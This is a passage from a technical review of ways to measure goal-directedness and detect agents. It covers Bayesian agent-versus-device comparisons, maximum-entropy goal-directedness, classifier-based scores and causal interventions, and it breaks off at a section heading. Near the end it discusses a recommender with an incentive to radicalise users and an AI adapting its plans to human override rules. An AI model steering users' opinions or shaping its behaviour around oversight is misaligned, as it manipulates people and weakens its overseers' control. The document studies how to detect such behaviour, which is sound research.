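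The printed numbers for two other runs are inconsistent. In one, the system goes round in circles for 25 steps. The printed scores are 18.01 for the device and 37.48 for the agent, a difference of 19.47, but the printed posterior implies 19.40. The device formula gives 18.08 for a four-step loop, which fits the posterior, so 18.01 is probably a misprint. In the other run, the system goes straight and turns whenever it meets a wall. The scores of 20.09 and 45.55 differ by 25.46, but the posterior implies 17.24, and it isn't clear which figure is wrong. The device description still wins by a huge margin in both runs (at least 30 million to 1 for the wall-follower). This is the result one would hope for, because a reflex explains the wall-follower's path better than a desire to avoid walls, which an observer might be tempted to attribute to it.

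These runs show only that the calculation gives sensible answers on clear cases. The experimenters chose the trajectories themselves, and the four balloons were the only possible goals. They did not compare the results with human judgements, though they say doing so would be informative.

### Priors for an observer who has no list

Instead of choosing the devices by hand, an observer can admit every device that a computer program could describe. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If some program predicts the system well, the weighted mixture of all the programs will soon predict it almost as well, because the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the record becomes. The observer can put the same kind of prior on goals, based on the length of the program that computes the reward.

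With this prior, however, the two classes are no longer very different. A computer program can contain a planner, which reads a description of a goal, works out the best actions and takes them. If the planner takes c bits to write, any agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe is also a device that takes about ℓ + c bits to describe. This is an application of the invariance theorem, by which changing from one general-purpose language to another lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter between them. So M_d is at least about 2^(−c) × M_g, and the odds in favour of "agent" cannot exceed about 2^c to 1, however long the record is.

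How much this matters depends on c, which in turn depends on the programming language. If c were 10, P(agent) could not rise above 0.999, which is hardly a restriction. In a language with a built-in planner, c would be close to zero, so P(agent) could never get much above ½ and nothing would clearly count as an agent. An assessor therefore also has to state which language they are assuming.

The speed prior reduces this problem by also taking into account how long a program needs to produce the output. A device that contains a planner must search through the consequences of its options before it acts, so it loses weight even if its program is short. A simple reflex loses much less. But the agent class now has an unfair advantage, because the observer works out the best actions for each goal without counting that computation against the agent. Since any device can also be redescribed as an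 agent with a made-up goal, the observer might then classify every device as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for this by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). A goal that takes 20 bits to describe then has a prior of 2^(−40). This penalises long goals equally whether they are made up or genuine, and the factor of 2 is offered only as an example, without a derivation. None of their gridworld runs used the Solomonoff or speed prior, so how well the correction works is an open question. A constant reward causes no difficulty, because it makes every action optimal. The agent formula then gives each action equal probability and predicts no better than chance.

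An earlier proposal does without a device class. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to state precisely the ethical view that one should satisfy the preferences of all beings, in a world made only of physics. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Nothing in it is marked as an agent, so he needed a way to attribute preferences to any pattern of cells. He uses

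P(u | structure) ∝ P(structure | u) × P(u),

where P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. The prior P(u) favours simple utility functions.

The likelihood term also handles outcomes that nearly everything brings about. Most structures increase entropy, for example, but nobody would normally call that their goal. In Oesterheld's formula, the probabilities of all the structures the chooser might pick must add up to 1. If a great many of them would increase entropy equally well, each gets only a small share, so finding one is only weak evidence that it has that goal. He relies on the formula assigning constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision, to structures without a purpose.

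### Small choices and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, raises two objections to the agents-and-devices method. The paper describes the method as a compression test, in which a system is an agent if a goal allows an observer to record its behaviour more briefly. (A likelihood of 2^(−n) corresponds to a code n bits long, so comparing likelihoods is equivalent to comparing code lengths.) The first objection is that some systems have too few possible behaviours for this test to work. The policy of a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it.

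The formulas confirm this. With two actions, one context and a goal with a single best action, the agent and device likelihoods are identical, so P(agent) is exactly 0.5 whatever the system does. That seems right, since nothing in such a record could favour a goal over a habit. The result changes if the situation varies. Suppose a mouse at a fork always turns towards the cheese, which is on the left in five trials and on the right in five. A device that sees where the cheese is has to learn a separate response for each side, so its likelihood is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese has a likelihood of 1/11, so P(agent) is about 0.77. With fifty trials on each side, it is about 0.96. The objection therefore applies to a choice made in one unchanging situation, and having only two actions is not a problem in itself.

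(The fork also exposes a flaw in averaging over every ε up to 1. A mouse that always turned away from the cheese would get the same score, as a cheese-seeker that nearly always makes mistakes. The remedy is to allow no ε higher than the error rate of a random mover.)

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method relies only on a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the method may wrongly classify it as an agent.

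The rock is probably an agent according to the formulas used in the gridworld. Suppose it could stay where it is or roll in any of three directions, and it stays for ten steps. If keeping the pipe blocked is one of four candidate goals and the others contribute nothing, the probability of this behaviour is 1/44 under the agent description and 1/286 under the device description. P(agent) is then about 0.87, the same as for the mouse, and it keeps rising as the rock stays in place, reaching 0.998 after 100 steps.

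Much of this comes from the particular device class. Before seeing any data, the method treats all ways of dividing probability among the four actions as equally likely, and in very few of them does one action get nearly all of it. The class is therefore slow to recognise something that always does the same thing. An agent's policy has only one unknown error rate, which the observer learns much faster. The obvious repair is to give devices the same form: one preferred action in each context, with mistakes at a rate ε. If each of the four actions has a prior of ¼ of being the preferred one, the device side also comes to 1/44, and P(agent) stays at about 0.5 for a record of any length. (Some of the agent's lead in the run straight to the balloon may have the same cause.)

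Adding candidate goals that the rock does not serve also lowers its score, but this is a poor remedy. Lowering the score to 0.5 takes 26 goals for the ten-step record and 1,751 for the 100-step record.

The observer has to appeal to simplicity to get the rock below one half. "It stays put" is a shorter description than "it keeps the pipe blocked", which must mention a pipe and a flow of water. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore favour the device. Oesterheld's discount helps less, because few objects are exactly the right size to block a given pipe. His formula would give the same result for a rock that rolled there by accident and an identical one that a plumber chose, although only the second is there to block the pipe.

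While the pipe stays as it is, "stays put" and "keeps the pipe blocked" predict exactly the same behaviour from the rock. An observer can only choose between them using a prior, which adds no information to the record of behaviour. Kenton and colleagues point out that the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, but an observer cannot learn this by watching the rock in the pipe it fits. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents. It works through six typical questions about what drives an agent's behaviour and shows that answering each one requires an experiment.

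## Measuring how well a goal predicts a policy

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how strongly a system pursues a goal, whereas the agents-and-devices method gives the probability that the system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines MEG as how much better than chance a candidate utility function predicts a policy's actions.

### From a goal to a prediction

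Predicting an imperfect system's behaviour from its goal requires a rule about its mistakes. Orseau and colleagues treated all mistakes at a given step as equally likely, while Baker and colleagues treated worse mistakes as less likely. MEG's rule comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which states that a forecaster should adopt the most random distribution that fits the known facts, because any other would add an assumption that the facts don't support. The only fact MEG holds fixed is the system's average utility.

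The entropy of a policy measures its randomness. It is the average of −ln π(a | h), summed over all decisions. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation has an entropy of zero, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, call this quantity causal entropy, because each action's probability depends only on what the system has observed by then, not on later states. The entropy of the whole trajectory would be the wrong quantity, since it also includes randomness in the environment. Maximising it would produce a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A mouse modelled this way would seem to prefer slippery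 floors, because skidding makes its path more random.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, of the policies that fit the known averages, the one with the most causal entropy is the safest forecast. If the true policy could be any of these, this forecast has the smallest worst-case prediction loss.

The maximum-entropy principle has been used to infer goals from imperfect behaviour. One test used five simulated flights of a helicopter that was trying to hover but chose its actions with some randomness. An earlier method looked for a cost function that would make the flights optimal, but none existed, and the controller it produced was poor. The maximum-entropy method produced a controller that performed at least as well as the flights it had learned from.

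MEG applies the principle in four steps:

1. Find every average utility that some policy could obtain, from the worst to the best.
2. For each of these, find the most random policy that obtains it. This is the forecast for a system with that goal and that level of competence.
3. Among these forecasts, find the one that gives the observed actions the highest average log probability.
4. Subtract the average log probability that a uniform guess would give them.

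If q stands for a forecast from step 2 and A is the number of possible actions, then

MEG(π, U) = max over q of the average under π of Σ [ln q(a | h) − ln(1/A)],

where the sum runs over the decisions in one run. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the unit is the nat.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues place a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

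Several policies obtain 0.6. For example, a mouse could always go to the cheese when it is on the left and go to it 60% of the time when it is on the right. That policy has an entropy of only 0.34 nats, because the mouse's behaviour is certain when the cheese is on the left. The most random of these policies goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on, and has an entropy of 0.50 nats.

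For a single decision, the most random policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. Baker and colleagues used the same form, but here it follows from the principle. At β = 0 the forecast is uniform, and as β grows it concentrates on the best action. A probability of 0.8 requires e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

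This forecast matches the mouse's behaviour exactly. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. Mice with other success rates have the following scores.

| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
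| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

A score can be read as evidence. Each trial with the 0.8 mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-based forecast over a uniform guess by about e^0.19 ≈ 1.2, so 24 trials typically bring the odds to about 100 to 1. The MEG stays at 0.19 however many trials are observed, because it describes the mouse's policy rather than the set of trials observed.

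An observer who has only a record of behaviour can estimate the score by averaging over that record. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, which is true if the forecast is fixed in advance but not if the observer picks the β that best fits the same record. Suppose a mouse moves at random and is watched once. Whether or not it gets the cheese, some β predicts that move perfectly, so its estimated score is 0.69, although its true score is 0. With ten trials the average error falls to about 0.05, and in long records it is negligible.

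### Scale, sign and bounds

Utility functions have no natural unit, so doubling all the utilities should not change the score. MEG stays the same because doubling halves the best β and doesn't change the set of possible forecasts. If β were fixed at 1, doubling would change the score. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more strongly directed at the same goal. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, doubling would make the forecast worse than chance.

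The same holds if one multiplies the utilities by −1, which is why the table is symmetrical. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a utility function is an accident, and that consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can simply make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. An assessor who wants to know what a system is trying to bring about should probably make this change.

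The score is never negative, because the forecasts always include the uniform policy, which is the most random of all policies that perform equally well. The score is at most ln A per decision, because no log probability exceeds zero. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so raw scores are not comparable between tasks of different sizes.

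The definition also implies a score of zero for a utility function that the system cannot affect, as in the grid without cheese. Every policy then obtains the same average utility, so the uniform policy is the only forecast.

### Computing the score over many decisions

When a system makes a series of decisions in an MDP, one finds the most random policy by soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. The value of an action at that point is just the utility it is expected to bring. At each earlier step, the calculation is

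Q(s, a) = the expected value of [utility now + V(next state)]

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ e^(β × Q(s, a)), summed over the actions in s

and the forecast gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × Q(s, a)). The formula for V is a softened maximum. If one replaces it with the ordinary maximum, the procedure finds the optimal policy.

Take the three-by-three grid again. The mouse has exactly four moves to get from one corner to the cheese in the opposite corner, and the utility is 1 if it ends there and 0 otherwise. As β grows, the forecast comes to give equal probability to each of the six shortest routes. This differs from choosing equally between the best moves at each step. After one move up, two of the three remaining routes begin by going right, so right gets a probability of ⅔. (The appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the limiting policy as uniform over the best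 actions, which is correct for a single decision but not in general for several.)

A mouse that always goes up, up, right, right gets a MEG of 4 ln 4 − ln 6 ≈ 3.75 nats for the cheese, out of a possible 5.55. The score is below the maximum because the goal doesn't help predict which of the six routes the mouse will take.

To find the best β, one starts anywhere and repeatedly moves it in proportion to

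(average utility of the observed policy) − (average utility of the forecast).

If the forecast obtains less than the system does, it is too random, and β goes up. For the 0.8 mouse, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the next values of β are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. The function being maximised has only one peak, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. For an optimal policy the best β is infinite, so the procedure approaches the correct score but never reaches it.

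### When nobody knows the goal

An assessor may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In that case, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves, such as the class of all utility functions of certain target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: preferring to get it, preferring not to, and not caring. The targets can also include an instruction that the system receives, which matters for a system that pursues whatever goal somebody gives it.

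The algorithm for this case represents the utility function by a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. It alternates between improving β, as before, and adjusting the parameters so as to raise the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the forecast does. (The printed version of the second update adds the step to β instead of to the parameters, which is evidently a misprint.)

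The function being maximised may now have many peaks, and the search can stop at a low one, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A high value shows that some utility function in the class predicts the policy well, but a low value may only mean that the search failed to find one.

The best-scoring goal may also be narrower than the real one. Suppose the mouse that always goes up, up, right, right wants the cheese, and the class of candidate goals contains every utility function of the cells it visits. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the successive cells on its route make that route the only optimal one, so this goal gets the full 5.55 nats, while the goal of reaching the cheese gets only 3.75.

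MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about steps on the way to a goal. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it is well fed next week only through whether it gets the cheese today. If it gets the cheese, it will be well fed with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A utility of 1 for being well fed then gives every policy the same average as a utility of 0.9 for getting the cheese and 0.1 for missing it. Any forecast based on a goal about next week's feeding is therefore also a forecast based on a goal about today's cheese. In general, if variables S carry all the influence of the decisions D on a later outcome T, then

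MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

They call S a pseudo-terminal goal because the system appears to want S for its own sake. The theorem is useful in practice because evidence that a system is pursuing a goal for next year should already be visible in what it brings about tomorrow. It also means a high score for the cheese can't show whether the mouse values the cheese itself or only what follows from it. But the theorem's condition is strict. If long walks to the cheese also used up the mouse's energy, its moves would affect next week through something other than the cheese, and the theorem would not apply.

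### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the system up one square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. When they treated the goal as unknown, they represented a utility function over the squares with a small neural network.

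In the first experiment they took policies that usually chose the best action but sometimes acted at random.

| Share of random actions | MEG for the actual reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but the score for the actual reward falls quickly. In the second experiment, an optimal policy scores 37.8, and making one action in ten random removes about 94% of that.

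A likely reason is that the policies make different kinds of mistakes from those the forecasts assume. A maximum-entropy forecast treats serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, but these policies step off the cliff as readily as they take a harmless detour. Allowing for the falls requires a β so low that the forecast is close to random everywhere. The policies' random actions also make them harder to predict, but this explains much less. With four possible moves and one action in ten random, a forecaster who knew the favoured move in every square would keep about three quarters of their lead over chance. The ε rule of Orseau and colleagues would suit these policies better, so the assumed pattern of mistakes is another choice for an assessor to state and vary.

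The second experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal region along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

As the region grows, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at the goal. The score for the actual reward drops by more than half, although it rises a little at the end. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high. As with the mouse's route, this is because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. A high score with an unknown goal therefore shows that some goal fits the policy well, but the policy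 may have been optimised for a different one.

The first row also illustrates the lower bound. If the neural network can represent the actual reward, the score with the goal unknown should be at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3 on average.

### Where the score can mislead

To compute MEG, the assessor needs a record of behaviour and the ability to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would obtain. Each adjustment of β requires another round of soft value iteration, which takes little compute in a grid of 40 squares but may be infeasible in a large environment. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and call them preliminary.

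The score also depends heavily on the target variables. If goals can be defined over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can be made to fit it, as explained earlier. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little, because the text is its action. Measuring it towards some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs, avoids this problem. If the target variables leave out the one that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. How finely the variables divide up the possible outcomes can also change the score.

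A low score may also reflect limited ability. The 0.8 mouse may want the cheese as much as any mouse could but have a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities, and infers those capabilities from the model's performance on subtasks.

MEG has no counterpart to the device class, so a high score only means that the goal predicts better than a uniform guess. The rock that blocks a pipe gets the full ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step if the assessor gives it four options, and zero if the assessor decides that a rock has none. The assessor can correct for this by scoring a fixed rule in the same units and comparing the two scores. For the mouse that always goes up until blocked and then right, the rule describing that route scores 5.55, while the goal of reaching the cheese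 scores 3.75.

MEG covers only the situations the system actually meets. If the robot with two rooms never moves and starts in A, a preference for A predicts everything it does, but if it starts in either room with equal probability, no preference between the rooms predicts its behaviour better than chance. Similarly, two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing the measure under interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

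### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute and doesn't need a candidate goal. They ask how much likelier a policy is to turn up if somebody optimises for a randomly chosen reward than if somebody picks a policy at random. In their basic version, the reward for each transition is a random number between −1 and 1, and the score is

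G(π) = P(π | optimise for a random reward) / P(π | pick a random policy).

A policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for many reward functions and below 1 if it is optimal for few. A second version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in all but a few places. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity and expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look far ahead.

Their definition also allows rewards for states, which makes it easy to apply to the two-room robot. A random reward is equally likely to make A or B the better room, and a random policy is equally likely to be any of the four. The table compares G with MEG when the robot makes ten moves and its goals can only be about rooms.

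| Policy | G | MEG per move, starting in A | MEG per move, starting in either room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in B | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Settles in A | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Shuttles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G covers the whole policy, including what the robot would do in a room it never enters, so it doesn't depend on where the robot starts. But it gives no information about which goal the robot has.

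Listing all reward functions is impossible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier. They generate half of the policies by optimising for random rewards and the other half at random, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the first group, Bayes' rule gives G = p / (1 − p). For the robot that settles in B, a perfect classifier would give p = ⅔ and so G = 2.

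The first test used 10,000 small random MDPs with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from those it visited. Optimised policies stayed in the same state less often and could directly reach more states. These clues were not enough to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense rewards.

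Such clues depend on the environments as much as on goal pursuit. In the two-room world, the shuttling robot has a G of 0 even though it never stays put, and the robots that settle in one room have the highest G.

The next test, in a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, supports this worry. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups. They then randomly changed 70 to 80 of the actions in policies trained on the taxi's ordinary reward. This made the taxi get stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly changed. Next they replaced every action with a different one, while ensuring that a taxi that had stayed in place still did, and the ratings did not change. They concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stays in place, and they describe the taxi results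 as inconclusive.

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations learned to distinguish sparse from dense feedback. It also correctly ranked models trained on a second set of mathematics problems by how sparse their feedback was, with the one-token models as the most sparse and the ten-token models between those and the dense ones. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for dense feedback.

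This is evidence that sparse feedback changes a network in recognisable ways, at least in copies of one model. It is weak evidence about goals. A model trained on one token per text is still learning to predict text, and nobody established independently that it pursued an outcome any more than the others did. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no agreed examples to check their classifiers against, and that the classifiers may have learned features of the fine-tuning process. Rajcic and Søgaard make the related criticism that researchers using this approach start from examples they take to be goal-directed and hope the classifier will generalise from them.

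## Changing the environment to see whether the policy adapts

A score such as MEG describes a policy in one environment, but Kenton and colleagues consider how the policy changes with the environment. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the pipe-blocking rock would not adapt.

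The definition makes one part of Dennett's idea precise. If a system takes an action because of what the action will cause, then changing what the action causes should change what the system does. The definition also distinguishes influence that a system seeks from influence that it merely has. For example, a mouse's feet warm the floor slightly, but the mouse would take the same route if they didn't.

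### A mouse on ice

A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse has to move before it knows where the cheese is.

The variables in a causal graph of this world are the mouse's choice (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes the second. Here the arrows are D → X → U.

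These three are object-level variables, which record what happens in a single run. Kenton and colleagues build a mechanised causal graph by giving each one a mechanism variable that represents the rule determining its value. The mechanism of X is the probability p that the mouse moves as intended, the mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, π.

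Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in Switzerland as in the Netherlands, even though their altitudes differ. An agent's decision rule is an exception, so to test whether a system is an agent, the experimenter looks for arrows that point into its decision rule, π.

With the original settings, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. The table shows what happens after a change in p or q. The last two columns give the choices of a mouse that adapts and a mouse that always goes right, with their chances of getting the cheese.

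| Setting | p | q | Better choice | Adapting mouse | Fixed mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | right | right (0.70) | right (0.70) |
| Cheese mostly on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | left | left (0.70) | right (0.30) |
| Ice reverses most moves | 0.25 | 0.9 | left | left (0.70) | right (0.30) |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | right | right (0.70) | right (0.70) |

The two mice behave identically in the original setting. Either change alone makes them behave differently, but making both at once does not, because the two reversals cancel out. Small changes don't make them behave differently either. The chance of finding the cheese by going right is ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), so lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces it from 0.70 to 0.55, and right is still the better choice. An experimenter therefore has to work out which changes would reverse the best policy for the suspected goal before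 concluding anything from a lack of response.

### Changes the system can learn about

The mouse can adapt only to changes it has a chance to notice. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which happen before agents select their policies, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for them to respond. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism and a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to several agents who each see only some of the interventions.

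Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly, with the mouse able to learn between runs but not during one. To change q, an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in most runs, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then estimates its rule from many more runs. Moving the cheese without warning in a single later run is instead an object-level intervention, and the mouse can't respond to it even if it wants the cheese.

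A mouse that adapts gives better evidence than one that doesn't, because a mouse that keeps going right may have no interest in cheese or may not have noticed the change. Even a perfect reasoner who knew that its chance of success was either 0.70 or 0.30 would typically need about 14 runs to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct value.

The mouse in the earlier grid needs a different test because it could see the cheese. If a mouse heads for the cheese wherever it sees it, changing q changes its moves but not its rule, because "go towards the cheese" is the best rule whatever q is. A simple reflex that turned the mouse towards cheese would produce the same moves, so moving the cheese rules out a fixed route but not a reflex. Reversing the ice separates a mouse that adapts from one with the reflex. When p is 0.25, the mouse that adapts learns to head away from the cheese and gets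 it three times in four, while the one with the reflex keeps heading towards it and gets it one time in four.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. The mouse on ice has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 pairs to test. If the mouse adapts, seven pairs yield arrows: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism to its own variable, p → π and q → π. If the mouse always goes right, the last two are missing.

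The adapting mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, though presumably the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To find what a system values for its own sake, the algorithm looks for terminal arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
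2. V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The arrow p → π fails the first test. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about its position and stops adapting to the ice. The arrow q → π passes the first test because U doesn't affect anything else in the graph. It also passes the second test, because the mouse stops adapting to the cheese if it slides to a random square whatever it chooses. Adapting would then gain it nothing.

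The second test excludes responses that don't depend on their effects. A mouse might drift towards whichever side smells more strongly of cheese, and go on doing so when its choices no longer affected where it ended up. Its rule would respond to q, but not for the sake of getting the cheese. (The test is harsh on creatures of habit. A real mouse that wanted the cheese might well keep turning towards it for some time after turning had become useless.)

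Algorithm 2 then identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the adapting mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither. For the fixed mouse there are no terminal arrows, so the algorithm finds no agent.

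Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph under five assumptions:

- each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another and not to those of any other agent;
- every agent maximises its expected utility, whatever mechanisms the experimenter imposes;
- an agent breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason;
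- only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem thus applies to systems made up of ideal agents and ordinary physical causes. It guarantees that the method finds such agents, but it doesn't show that everything that adapts is one. The method still finds the decisions under weaker conditions, but it may produce false positives. These conditions include that the model contains either the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and that some intervention changes the agent's best policy.

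The first assumption fails in some realistic cases. Kenton and colleagues find that Algorithm 2 treats a person and a robot as one agent if they share a utility function. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only through someone else's response to its decision rule.

The number of experiments required is a practical obstacle. In reply to a reader, Kenton estimated, without having considered it in detail, that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But to establish that an arrow is absent, the published algorithm tries every combination of values for the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kenton suggests merging variables when there are too many. He expects that one could still tell whether there are any agents, but not how many, though he has no results to confirm this.

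### Two models that needed correcting

One can use the definition to check a causal model without running the experiments, by asking which variables would respond to changes in which others. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a proposal for safer content recommendation. Recommenders may nudge people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not the actual clicks. In their graph, the content affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

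That conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose calm articles get 10 clicks per hundred readers. Angry articles would get 8 if they didn't change readers' views, but they get 12 because they make some readers more extreme. A model fitted to past clicks predicts 12 for angry articles, so the recommender shows them. If angry articles stopped changing readers' views, retraining on new data would lower the prediction to 8, and the recommender would show calm articles instead.

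The recommender's policy therefore responds to how its content changes people. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the later opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the policy. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind another way of producing the predictions, but the original graph is the same in both cases. They propose trusting conclusions drawn from such a graph only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

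The other correction concerns AI systems whose actions a person can override. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the system's policy as if it were an ordinary variable, with an arrow into it from the override, which could suggest that the system sees each override before it acts. In the corrected model, the system sees only the current state when it acts, but its policy responds to the person's rule for overriding it. For example, a robot might learn in training that someone usually stops it from taking the stairs, and plan another route without knowing whether anyone would stop it today.

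### Carey's objection

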